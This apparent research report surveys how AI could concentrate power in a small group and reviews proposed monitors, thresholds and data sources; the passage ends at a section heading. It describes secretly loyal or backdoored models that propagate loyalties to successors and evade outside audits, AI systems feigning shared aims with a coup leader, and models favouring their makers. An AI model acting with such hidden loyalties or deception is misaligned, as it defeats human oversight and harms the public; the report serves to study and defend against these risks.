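# Dashboards and action thresholds for monitoring AI power concentration

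## What AI power concentration is and what monitoring it would mean

AI power concentration occurs when a small group gains unchecked power over others through its control of AI systems. The group might be a head of state and a few aides, the executives of one company, or a handful of generals. Their power is unchecked when courts, legislatures, voters, competitors and their own staff can no longer stop or remove them. Monitoring means collecting evidence, under rules written beforehand, on whether a group is moving towards that position, and linking that evidence to action while action can still work.

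The main text in this young literature is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It examines how one person or a very small group could use AI to seize a state, even an established democracy. *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, considers a more extreme outcome in which a few people make all the important decisions about the future. A successful coup in one country may be only a step towards that outcome. Monitoring needs to use the less extreme outcome as its standard, because an alarm that waited for the more extreme one would come after most of the harm.

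### What the term leaves out

Market concentration is how much of a market a few firms or countries hold. It is easy to measure, but it can easily be mistaken for unchecked power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, puts every layer on one comparable index and finds that concentration rises further upstream from the models. A high figure doesn't show whether anyone can still overrule the dominant firm. A chipmaker without serious rivals may obey every court order, while a president could gain unchecked power with software from five competing suppliers. Still, the study cites an argument by Zingales that a firm that dominates its market can afford to buy political influence and has good reason to want it, so that economic and political concentration reinforce each other.

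Some definitions also cover economic effects. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, puts power centralisation and the unfair distribution of benefits in a single category. One anonymous participant cited the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 as fairly conclusive evidence, but that share doesn't indicate whether a government can still regulate any of them.

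In ordinary democratic backsliding, a leader working within the political system gradually removes checks on their power. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that the leader usually fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists, then changes the law to move power to the executive. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. A leader can do all this without AI. Backsliding becomes AI power concentration when control of AI systems contributes substantially to removing checks, for instance when software replaces officials who would have objected. This boundary will often be hard to draw. According to 80,000 Hours, even the line between backsliding and an executive coup, in which a head of state takes ultimate control of the government, is blurry and political.

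AI power concentration leaves some humans in charge, unlike an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves. The two can overlap. Forethought considers it possible that a coup leader could rely on AI systems that only pretend to share his aims and later push him aside. The distinction still affects what to measure, because tests for takeover look for systems that disobey or deceive their operators. A system that did exactly what its operator wanted could pass all of these tests and still help that operator overthrow a government.

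### Three mechanisms

Rulers depend on soldiers, police officers and clerks to carry out their orders, and any of these people can refuse, stall or leak. Forethought describes how AI could remove this dependence. In this scenario, AI systems become good enough to do these jobs, and institutions adopt them because of military competition or to make administration cheaper. The leader then pushes for systems that follow the leader's own instructions, and can plausibly justify this because a head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces. Once AI has replaced enough of the staff, the leader can carry out orders that human officers would have refused. The public also loses leverage, because strikes have little effect on a state that relies on machines for its work.

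A coup may need only a small share of a military's forces. Davidson follows Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* in treating a coup as a contest over expectations, in which soldiers go along once they believe that everyone else has. Very small forces have succeeded this way. 80,000 Hours cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. On AXRP, Davidson suggested that a plotter could succeed with the secret loyalty of 10 per cent of a force's AI systems if the other 90 per cent defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. By that reasoning, an alarm threshold set at the automation of half an army would be far too high.

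A small group could also gain power through exclusive access to the strongest AI systems, even if the government and army don't use them widely. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as training costs rise, as the first project to automate AI research pulls ahead, or as a government merges the projects. Access within each project would also narrow as management restricts dangerous capabilities and AI replaces researchers who used to need access. A few executives or officials could then have far better planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design capabilities than anyone who might oppose them.

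Restricting access can concentrate power, but it is also an ordinary safety measure, which makes it hard to monitor. 80,000 Hours says that tight limits on dangerous capabilities can prevent catastrophic misuse, but that badly designed limits could leave those capabilities with a handful of people. Forethought recommends sharing the capabilities with several independent groups, such as auditors and legislators from all major parties, or at least letting those groups observe how the few people with access use them. A count of people with access is therefore weak evidence, because ten employees who report to one chief executive provide less of a check than three people who answer to different institutions.

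The remaining mechanism is loyalty built into the systems themselves, which can be open or hidden. For open loyalty, Forethought imagines military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as secretly loyal when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and has not disclosed this. Secret loyalties are worrying because models could pass them on. A chief executive whose AI workforce obeys him could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, that generation could do the same to its successors, and one of the successors might end up controlling weapons. Exclusive access makes secret loyalties easier to hide, since outside auditors with weaker tools would be less likely to find them.

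Parts of this already exist in primitive form. Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that developers can train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into models whose weights are public, and that auditors who can test a model only from outside fail to detect them. Kwon and colleagues also mention a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

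A preregistered experiment found a milder effect. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates, and scored how favourable each answer was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own maker's controversies more favourably than other companies'. The experiment found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. On a scale from 0 (no partiality) to 1 (total partiality), xAI's models scored 0.15. Finke and Casper leave the cause open, so the result does not meet the definition of a secret loyalty, which requires intent. Shielding a company's reputation is also far less serious than helping it take over a state. The method is more useful to a monitor than the result, because ordinary use would not have revealed the pattern and finding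 it took a large statistical test.

### Whose power, and over whom

Anyone monitoring AI power concentration has to specify which governments, companies, offices or people they are tracking. Whom they track depends on the kind of power at stake.

The worry about power over governments is that someone could capture the state. Forethought thinks leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and senior military officials are the most likely to try. Monitoring this risk would mean tracking the command rules for autonomous weapons, access to models without safeguards, and who can alter a model before an army buys it.

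Monitoring the power of governments over citizens means looking at ministries, police forces and intelligence agencies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) points out that AI does not originate authoritarian practices but dramatically cuts the cost and labour of surveillance at scale. Monitoring should therefore track how many people an agency can watch, under what authority, and how many humans have to agree.

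Companies can hold power over the people and institutions that depend on them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a cloud market that has consolidated around a few providers, and a possible future in which people need AI systems controlled by a handful of corporations to take part in society. Monitoring this power would mean tracking whether institutions such as ministries and hospitals depend on model developers and infrastructure owners so heavily that they could not change supplier if they had to.

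Real cases will span more than one of these categories. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* imagined three large AI companies amassing data and selling it to a government, which uses it for surveillance. Remedies can also affect more than one category. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for companies to grab power but easier for officials to do so. A monitor that tracked only companies would record that oversight as an improvement and miss the possible increase in risk from officials.

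### Reasons for doubt

All of this is quite speculative. Forethought argues from invented scenarios and the history of ordinary coups, and says that all three mechanisms depend on AI far more capable than what existed when it wrote in April 2025. Timing is also disputed. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same chance of full automation of all occupations only by 2116.

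Existing checks may also hold. Coups in mature democracies are very rare. 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the world's most pressing, but its article on the subject gives reasons for doubt. Useful capabilities may hit a ceiling, automated AI research may give no developer a lasting lead, and people who hold power today, including voters and the press, will fight to keep it if they can tell what is going on. Would-be usurpers might also hesitate to rely on AI that could act against them. The article notes that no single company yet earns as much as 1 per cent of world output.

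*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentration alone does not show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow, and that anyone who predicts either has to explain why the available correction mechanisms would fail. That seems right, and it implies that a monitor should track these mechanisms at least as closely as AI capabilities. If courts keep overruling ministries and auditors keep getting access, the readings will support those who doubt such predictions.

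### From observation to response

Several researchers have proposed ways to monitor AI power concentration. Whatever they measure, acting on the results takes the same steps: collecting observations, turning them into indicators, combining the indicators, comparing the result with a threshold, deciding what to do, and responding. The hypothetical example that follows shows each step.

Suppose an agency may run AI surveillance on a person only after three officials sign the order: a senior officer of the agency, a lawyer at the justice ministry and a judge. The government then issues a decree assigning the lawyer's check to software. The published decree is the observation, which an analyst uses to update an indicator. An indicator is an observable quantity or event that serves as evidence about something nobody can observe directly. Here it is the number of people outside the agency who must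 approve an order, which has fallen from two to one. The analyst wants to know how hard it would be to turn the surveillance on political opponents. The number of required approvals is an imperfect measure of that, because one judge who often refuses is a stronger check than two officials who sign everything.

So the analyst adds other indicators. For example, orders may have risen from 200 to 900 a month, and the share that the judge refuses may have dropped from 8 to 1 per cent. The analyst can combine the three figures in a composite index, which turns them into one number by a stated rule, or in a dashboard, which shows them side by side.

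The people who run the monitor set a threshold in advance, which is a level, rate of change or event that requires a stated response. Here the threshold is fewer than two outside approvers combined with a doubling of orders within a year, and the figures meet both conditions. Under an automatic trigger, the response begins without a further decision. Under discretionary judgment, a named panel first reviews the evidence, and might learn that the decree expires in sixty days and was a response to a backlog after a terrorist attack. The response could follow a ladder, in which each step is more serious than the last and has its own threshold. This response ladder could start with a public question to the minister, go on to a parliamentary inquiry and end with a court order suspending the system.

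Any link in the monitoring chain can fail while the rest work. Monitors cannot observe a secret decree, and if nobody has the authority to act when a threshold is crossed, the result is publicity but no action. Monitoring can also raise false alarms when no dangerous concentration is under way, or fail to warn when one is.

Intelligence services have long used a similar sequence, called indications and warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies it to AI that escapes human control. It distinguishes indicators, which are behaviours that would in theory signal the threat, from indications, which are documented evidence that those behaviours have occurred. The distinction also matters for monitoring power concentration, because even a long list of indicators remains theoretical until someone has data on them.

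### Why timing matters

Some steps towards concentrated power may be very hard to undo. 80,000 Hours argues that if machines do the economic and military work, citizens can't resist by withholding their labour or using force. It adds that a government run by AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's values after the dictator dies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* claims that concentration through AI infrastructure will be nearly impossible to reverse once established. That claim is stronger than the evidence for it, since governments have broken up dominant companies before, but it is more plausible for the seizure of an automated army.

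This is why the difference between leading and lagging indicators matters. A leading indicator changes before the concentration of power is complete, and a lagging one changes only afterwards. The dissolution of a parliament and a fall in a country's democracy rating the following year are both lagging indicators. The number of officials who must approve a surveillance order can be a leading indicator, as can a change in who may command autonomous weapons. The drawback of leading indicators is that they also change for innocent reasons. For example, governments often simplify approval procedures without trying to concentrate power.

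The routes differ in speed. A military coup is abrupt and unmistakable, but there may be only hours to respond once it becomes visible. An executive coup can take years, and Davidson described it on AXRP as fuzzier, with people identifying the decisive moment only near the end. Hadshar, in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, drew attention to gradual dynamics as well as deliberate grabs. For the slow routes, the people running a monitor have time but no obvious event to use as a threshold, so they have to choose a point within a gradual change and defend that choice.

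Evidence may also become scarcer as the danger grows. Building a private army today takes many people and a long time, and Forethought points out that somebody would notice. Replacing staff with AI removes people who might refuse to take part, and it also leaves far fewer employees who might talk to a journalist or an inspector. A monitor that relies on insiders would therefore lose its sources at about the time the danger was greatest.

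## Proposals for a monitor: what each would measure and for whom

No monitor devoted to AI power concentration seems to be running yet. Researchers and funders have proposed several designs since January 2025, and at least two public websites track something similar. Most of the designs rely on statistics, published documents or expert opinion, so they would still have some evidence after AI had replaced the staff who might have disclosed information. But the designs differ over whose power to track, and one that suits one kind of concentration can miss another entirely.

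### Power as a relation between groups

The AI Power Disparity Index, which academics in the United States and Australia proposed in September 2025, treats power as a relation between two actors, an old idea in political science. A has power over B when A's wants change what B does, in the direction A wants. On this view, no single number can describe how powerful a company is, because it may dominate universities but have little influence over a parliament. The index would instead describe each relationship with a vector, a list of six entries: bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A and cost to B.

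Suppose A is a developer and B is a defence ministry that uses A's model to plan supply flights. The bases are the resources A could draw on, such as the model, its engineers and its money, which have no effect until A uses them. The means are the ways A can use them, such as lobbying or warning that it may withdraw the model. The scope is the part of B's behaviour that A can affect, such as whether the ministry demands outside audits of the software it buys. The degree is how much A changes the probability of that behaviour. If the warning cuts the chance that the ministry demands audits from 60 to 35 per cent, the degree is 25 percentage points. Nobody can observe either probability, so experts would have to estimate both.

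The cost to A includes the lobbyists' pay and the contract it would lose by carrying out its threat. The framework defines the last entry, the cost to B, inconsistently, as the cost of complying in its text and the cost of refusing in its main diagram. These two costs have opposite effects on A's power. A ministry that would have to ground its flights if it refused is very much in A's power, whereas one that finds compliance expensive may well resist.

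The ministry also has power over the developer, and that power needs its own vector. The designers begin with four groups (academia, civil society, the technology sector and government), which makes twelve one-way relationships and 72 entries. They suggest that the technology sector could be split into ten actors, which would raise the totals to 156 relationships and 936 entries. The true number of entries would be higher still because one scope can contain many actions, each with its own degree.

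The designers have not chosen the indicators that would fill these entries. They want to use a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views after each, until the answers stop changing. The experts would come from all four groups. Anonymity matters because some participants hold power over others, and a campaigner might defer to a company's engineer in an open meeting. In the first round, the experts would judge whether the index is feasible. Later rounds would cover data sources, the audience, who should publish the results and how often. The finished index would contain a power profile for each actor, a set of scores for each pair and a written report. So far only the framework exists, which is the first of ten steps in the standard handbook on composite indices.

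The designers do not name an ideal balance of power. They argue that some disparities are desirable, since governments should arguably have more say over regulation than companies do. That is reasonable, but it leaves the index without a threshold for concern. If the index showed that the developer's hold over the ministry had grown by a third, readers would have to decide for themselves whether to object.

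The grouping is a bigger weakness for monitoring AI power concentration. A president who uses AI to sideline the courts shifts power within the government group, and an index that treats government as one actor could miss it. Dividing the state into executive, legislature, courts and army would help much more than dividing the technology sector into ten. The designers also limit the index to power that actors exercise, not capacities they hold in reserve. A general whose drone fleet is secretly loyal to him might exercise no extra power until the day of the coup. The entry for bases could include the fleet, but only if somebody outside the plot knew about it.

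Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, also map power among four actors, but theirs are people, the state, enterprises and a subset of AI systems. They count an AI system as an actor when others have to organise their behaviour around it and cannot easily bypass or override it. This definition concerns the system's role in society and leaves aside whether it is conscious. They divide power into five kinds: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over the stories that shape opinion), authoritative (over binding rules) and physical. For each kind, they ask which two actors are competing and what could shift power between them. For example, the state and the people compete over authoritative power. The state gains power during a pandemic or a security crisis, and the AI surveillance it introduces may outlast the emergency.

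This map treats AI as a separate actor, so if a company's ranking software changes what voters read, the map could show power moving to AI when it has moved to the executives who set the software's objective. The monitor would also need to record who controls each system.

The paper is more helpful on when monitoring should lead to action. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that monitoring needs trigger conditions that signal when to intervene, because policymakers who mistake a temporary surge of power for a lasting change will act too early or too late. Their suggested quantitative triggers are a market concentration index, a gap in epistemic power above a defined level, and a jump in a volatility score, which would rate how quickly a balance of power could break down. Their qualitative triggers are the systematic failure of actors' checks on one another, the erosion of social capital,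 and a collapse of legitimacy. They also want people who live under these systems to be able to report failed checks.

None of these triggers is specific enough to use. The paper gives no values for the concentration index, no formula for epistemic power or volatility, no data source for the triggers, and no office that has to respond. One trigger, a collapse of legitimacy, would also come very late. The paper does discuss responses, including independent boards that can revoke a government's authority to use a system, but it doesn't match them to triggers. The closest it comes to a working threshold is the sunset clause, which shuts down an emergency AI system on a set date unless someone renews it, so everyone can tell when it takes effect.

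### Human influence and public revenue

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people in general could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, even if nobody is trying to seize power. Their metrics therefore track humanity's influence as a whole rather than that of any one government or company.

The proposed economic metrics would report AI's share of GDP alongside labour's share, which has stayed at around 60 per cent in the United States for over a century. They would also track how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and how wealth is divided between AI-heavy and human-centred industries. The cultural metrics include the proportion of popular content that humans create, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI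 are, and tests of whether AI can write persuasive prose or invent ideologies. The political metrics include the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces; and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

Some of these measures, particularly the role of AI in security forces, would also help to detect AI power concentration. But national averages can miss it. Labour's share of GDP could stay at 60 per cent while an army automated a tenth of its forces, and Davidson thought controlling a tenth might be enough for a coup in some circumstances. Labour's share could also fall a long way in a country where courts and elections still worked.

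Kulveit and colleagues also want early warnings of feedback between these areas, such as AI taking part in lobbying, which companies use to turn money into political influence. They set no thresholds, leaving the points beyond which human influence is critically compromised as an open research question, and they admit that many of the systems they want to measure lack an external reference point. They also do not say which institution should collect the figures. They propose interventions, including mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but do not specify a metric that would trigger any of them.

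Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, does calculate a threshold. It concerns public finance: how productive AI would have to become before a state could fund a large transfer to its citizens from AI income. The benchmark is 11 per cent of GDP, or about $12,000 a year for each American adult. In simplified form, the budget balances when

b = Θ × (1 − c) × R

Here b is the transfer as a share of GDP, Θ is the share of AI income that the public captures through taxes or ownership, c is the share that operating and compliance costs consume, and R is the income from automated capital as a share of GDP. R rises as AI becomes more productive at tasks machines can already do, so Nayebi solves for the productivity at which the two sides are equal. With Θ at 14.5 per cent, based on the effective US federal corporate tax rate, and c at 60 per cent, the result is about 5.6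 times today's automation productivity. If the public captured a third of AI income, 3.2 times would be enough.

The first of those results would require AI capital to earn more than the whole economy produces, which is impossible. A state that captures 14.5 per cent of the 40 per cent of AI income left after costs receives 5.8 per cent of that income, so funding a transfer of 11 per cent of GDP would require AI income of about 190 per cent of GDP. The formula allows this because it holds the ratio of capital to output fixed while productivity rises. On these assumptions, no level of AI productivity would fund the transfer at the current American rate of capture. At one-third capture, AI income would have to reach about 83 per cent of GDP, which is possible in principle but extreme.

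Even if the arithmetic is sound, this threshold could not serve as an alarm for AI power concentration, because crossing it is good news: the gains have become large enough to share. A more concentrated AI industry also lowers the threshold, since bigger profits give the state more to capture. Nayebi stresses that this is a fiscal result, not an endorsement of monopoly.

The dashboard at the end of the paper is more useful than the threshold because it assigns each series to a type of agency. Statistical agencies and independent evaluators would estimate AI productivity and the share of tasks open to automation. Tax and finance authorities would publish the rate of public capture, competition authorities would monitor market structure, labour agencies would measure how much AI helps workers, and infrastructure and sector regulators would report costs. Each series would include its methods,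 uncertainty and variation between sectors.

Nayebi also attaches a different response to each pattern. If capability rises while public capture stays weak, governments should demand more disclosure and enforce tax rules. If profits concentrate and competition declines, they should make rival systems work together and regulate the market. If AI visibly helps workers but profits remain modest, the response is training, bargaining and standards for public services. This is closer to a set of working rules than anything in the other designs, but Nayebi doesn't say how weak capture must be, or how fast capability must rise, before governments should respond. Nayebi leaves turning the dashboard into policy triggers to later work, and says the benchmark should not determine policy mechanically.

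If a government captured more AI income, Nayebi's dashboard would show progress. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government has less reason to listen to its citizens if it hands out AI wealth and no longer depends on their taxes. The effect on AI power concentration depends on who controls the money. An annual budget that parliament can reject is much less worrying than a fund run from the president's office, so a monitor would have to record who controls the income as well as the amount.

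### Watching for particular events

Other proposals would follow what governments and developers do, case by case. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, a funding call that closed on 2 July 2026, lists "situation monitoring" among twelve priority areas. It names three kinds of change to track:

- relations between the government and frontier developers, both formal and informal, especially when someone applies pressure or wants an agreement kept secret;
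- the use of AI in critical government functions, and the rules that guide it;
- the internal policies of frontier companies and how those companies use their own systems.

The list's main advantage is that it covers companies, officials and the dealings between them, so it could catch a case in which stronger oversight of a company gave an official too much control over it. Longview Philanthropy wants the results to reach people who can react quickly, as well as the general public. It suggests legal analysis, or an independent team working with open-source intelligence (evidence from publicly available material).

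Typical grants run from $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months. That could pay for a small team, but a monitor may need several years of readings before anyone can tell an unusual month from an ordinary one. Larger renewals are possible after a successful start. It is not yet publicly clear which monitoring projects, if any, the call will support.

The monitoring part of the call contains no thresholds, but in another part Longview Philanthropy says it would fund work on something similar, red lines with publicly visible triggers for the systems that AI companies provide to governments. For instance, a company could promise to stop supplying a police force that ignored a court order. This would make the company responsible for acting, but it would lose a customer by doing so, which would give it a financial reason to decide that the line had not been crossed.

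Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes an open-source intelligence programme focused on the state. The programme would first work out what to monitor, then build an automated tracker of executive orders, agency directives, memos, emergency declarations, and procurement and reclassification decisions. Staff would also file systematic freedom-of-information requests for contracts, deployment decisions and usage logs, and publicly report the most important developments. The intended users are civil society groups that can put pressure on a government.

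Official documents are a good source of leading indicators because a government often has to issue an order or sign a contract before it can use a system. They also come with a date and a responsible office, so they are easier to check than an expert's estimate of influence. Secrecy limits this approach, and Forethought concedes that classified areas may be both the hardest to monitor and the most relevant. Its main worry, however, is how much difference such work would make. If "reclassification" includes making open records secret, the tracker could at least note where information had disappeared.

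The article proposes the tracker for others to build and sets no thresholds for it. It cites the Federation of American Scientists as a precedent for civilian monitoring of a secretive field. Manhattan Project veterans founded the federation in 1945, and it later produced a widely respected public count of the world's nuclear arsenals.

In the same article, Forethought makes a separate proposal that goes further towards action. It wants the US government to keep comprehensive logs of its AI use, with software that automatically flags suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, ideally a congressional committee or something like the secret court that reviews foreign-intelligence surveillance. This could cover classified work that a public tracker cannot. It would need legislation, and the government would have to give the software access to its logs. Someone would also have to define "suspicious",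 because an AI system that obeyed an unlawful order might not behave oddly.

### Monitors already running

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, hosts a general monitor of AI incidents that draws on news articles. One entry, *Analysis Warns of AI Infrastructure Concentration Risks* (OECD, 2026), groups articles from May about a few large technology companies' growing hold on computing infrastructure. According to its AI-generated summary, no specific incident or harm has yet occurred. Tracking incidents works well for crashes and frauds, which happen on a particular day, but power can build up for years without an incident. Until one occurs, the entries reflect how often journalists write about the subject.

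Artificial Intelligence Monitor's *Concentration Index*, which was online by June 2026, rates the level and direction of concentration in parts of the AI industry. In one edition, computing power was "extreme" and concentrating, foundation models were "high" and stable, and applications were "moderate" and dispersing. The index also tracks data, talent, capital and access to regulators, and its notes cite that week's developments. The ratings are weak evidence because they appear without a named operator or an explanation of the method. They also mostly describe market concentration, which is not the same as unchecked power.

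### How the designs compare

The proposed monitors would record different things about the imaginary surveillance decree in the previous section, which replaced a justice ministry lawyer with software. Forethought's tracker could record the decree on the day of publication, and a team funded by Longview might do the same. Kulveit and colleagues' metrics would show a slightly larger role for AI in security at the next count. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' map would show the state gaining authority over the people, but nobody has said how many checks must fail before the failure is systematic. The AI Power Disparity Index might show that the government could now influence citizens with fewer resources, while missing the loss of the lawyer's veto because it lay inside the government. Nayebi's dashboard might show no change or a small saving.

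| Design | Whose power | Threshold | Who must act | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Power Disparity Index | Four groups over one another | None | Nobody named | Framework |
| Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues | People, state, enterprises, AI systems | Types of trigger, no values | Nobody named | Framework |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Humanity's overall influence | Open research question | Nobody named | List of metrics |
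| Nayebi | Firms' and the public's claims on AI income | Fiscal only | Agencies named for measuring | Model and outline of a dashboard |
| Longview Philanthropy | Governments and developers | None for monitoring | Companies, under proposed red lines | Funding call, closed |
| Forethought | Government | None | Oversight bodies would receive flags from logs | Proposal |
| OECD | No fixed target | None | Nobody named | Running |
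| Artificial Intelligence Monitor | Leading firms, mainly | Ratings without a stated response | Nobody named | Running |

All of the designs would collect or organise evidence, but few say when it should lead to action, and even fewer say who should act. Nayebi gives agencies clear duties to measure and publish, but doesn't say which of them must start a response or what happens if it refuses. Forethought's flags would at least reach people with legal powers, but the committee or court could still read a flag about the surveillance decree and do nothing, because the proposal sets no deadline for a reply and no penalty for failing to give one.

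## What can be observed today and what cannot

A committee that received a flag about the surveillance decree would need more facts before it could act, such as how often the agency uses the software, who supplies it and on what terms. Some facts like these are public, others are held by companies or government agencies, and a few may not be recorded anywhere. The table covers seven quantities that would help a monitor detect AI power concentration.

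| Quantity | Who holds the data | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns and directs the largest computing clusters | Companies, though part is public | Estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements |
| Who inside a company can use unreleased models, and for what | Companies | Organisation charts from three developers |
| How computing power is divided between customers and internal work | Companies | Rough figures for OpenAI |
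| Which military, police and intelligence decisions AI carries out | Agencies, often in classified records | Press reports |
| How many human approvals remain in a chain of command | Scattered across agencies, perhaps never counted | Individual laws and orders that are public |
| Terms of government contracts | Agencies and suppliers | Values of some contracts |
| Whether a model has hidden loyalties | Nobody, except whoever planted one | Experiments with detection methods |

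Human approvals are the hardest of these to classify. Approval rules may appear in statutes, manuals or software settings, and someone would have to find them all and recount after every change. Some agencies may do this internally, but the public trackers described below are not designed for it.

Even the company that supplies a model may not know how a government uses it. Forethought points out that government contracts often require zero data retention, which means the company keeps no record of what officials asked the model to do. If the work is also classified, the agency may hold the only record. Forethought also reports that, under a recent US executive order, parts of the government get frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. A complete list of people with access to unreleased models would therefore have to include government officials as well as company staff.

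### Computing power

Outsiders know most about computing power, because a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, finds sites through news reports and satellite images, checks permits and company disclosures, and estimates each site's power, chips and cost. Its *AI Data Centers* covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment.

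Coverage of AI data centres has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* began with 13 American sites, which held about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's research page *AI data centers* estimates the share at 44 per cent across 86 sites in September 2026. The method also works outside the United States. Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest site.

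That largest site is the 1,246-megawatt Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The next largest are Amazon's site at New Carlisle, built for Anthropic, and Oracle's site at Abilene, built for OpenAI. In both cases the owner could switch the chips off but the tenant decides what they compute, so a monitor would need to record both the owner and the tenant.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. This overstates the share the five companies use themselves, because the source dataset, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, counts rented chips under the company that owns them, not the customer using them.

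Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each developer uses, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. In December 2025, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. But the 90 per cent range for OpenAI runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million, and the one for Google DeepMind from 1.01 to 2.55 million. At the extremes of these ranges, OpenAI could have had twice as much computing power as Google DeepMind, or half as much. The estimates are therefore too imprecise for an alarm that depends on one developer pulling ahead of its nearest rival.

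Satellite images also can't show what the chips are doing. Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between serving customers and R&D in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI is unsure how much of Google's and Meta's computing power even reaches their frontier AI labs. The split between customer and internal use would be a valuable leading indicator, because a developer that began keeping its best models to itself might move chips to internal work. But the same shift could precede an ordinary product launch, so the monitor would also have to know what the internal work was for.

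Epoch AI also maintains a database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems, which it says tracks the computing power, data, hardware and money that went into each. The database can include only systems that somebody has described, so it is a poor guide to models that companies keep secret.

### Company disclosures

Several of the missing company figures correspond to questions in the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large, general model that others can build products on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point for an adequate disclosure. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources used to build the model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. Two people scored each indicator independently, agreeing 89 per cent of the time, and companies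 could then contest the results.

The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Several of the weakest areas matter for monitoring power. On average, companies earned 15 per cent of the points on the properties of their training data, 25 per cent on usage, 26 per cent on computing power and 29 per cent on impact. OpenAI and Anthropic earned none of the nine points on computing power.

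One impact indicator covers the five largest government contracts for the model. Amazon, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI earned no impact points, so none adequately disclosed those contracts. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosed how they organise the staff who build and deploy their flagship model. None of the 100 indicators covers who inside a company may use a model before release.

High scores need careful reading too. A developer can earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming whoever has it. This probably explains how Writer got full marks on usage even though Wan and colleagues report that no company gave detailed figures for how much people use its flagship model. Developers also earn points for disclosure regardless of what they disclose, so one that published a chart showing a single executive in charge of all decisions could earn the same point as one that disclosed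 an independent board.

### Government use

Outsiders depend heavily on journalists to learn how governments use AI. *Tracking Uses of AI in the Trump Administration* (2026), by the American watchdog group Revolving Door Project, collects press reports on the federal executive branch and adds critical commentary. The group last updated it on 18 August 2026. It concentrates on uses that replace federal workers or undermine transparency and due process, so it is a biased sample of government AI use, but a relevant one for monitoring power concentration.

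One entry describes ImmigrationOS, a platform on which the Department of Homeland Security can do everything from approving raids to assigning people to deportation flights. Another reports that the government's chief information officer said AI was "100%" how the administration planned to compensate for lost staff, after more than 148,000 civil servants had left. Reports like these show that a system exists and roughly what it does. They seldom show how much judgment officials still exercise, such as whether an officer who uses ImmigrationOS to approve a raid studies the case for an hour or accepts a suggestion in two seconds.

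The tracker also cites figures for the scale of government use of AI. The *Washington Post* counted nearly 3,000 uses at 29 federal agencies in 2025, and the Brookings Institution counted more than 3,600 at 41 agencies. Both found rapid growth, but these counts give a scheduling chatbot the same weight as a facial-recognition tool. Spending is somewhat more informative. The value of surveillance technology contracts at the two main immigration enforcement agencies rose from $310 million in 2025 to a record $513 million in 2026, but the total doesn't show what the contracts allow the agencies to do.

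Military and intelligence use is even harder to track. Forethought mentions reports that Anthropic's model Claude was used in the US raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and for targeting in Iran. A monitor that relied only on the press might hear about a few dramatic operations and miss the routine decisions in which AI had replaced officers.

### Four defects in the data

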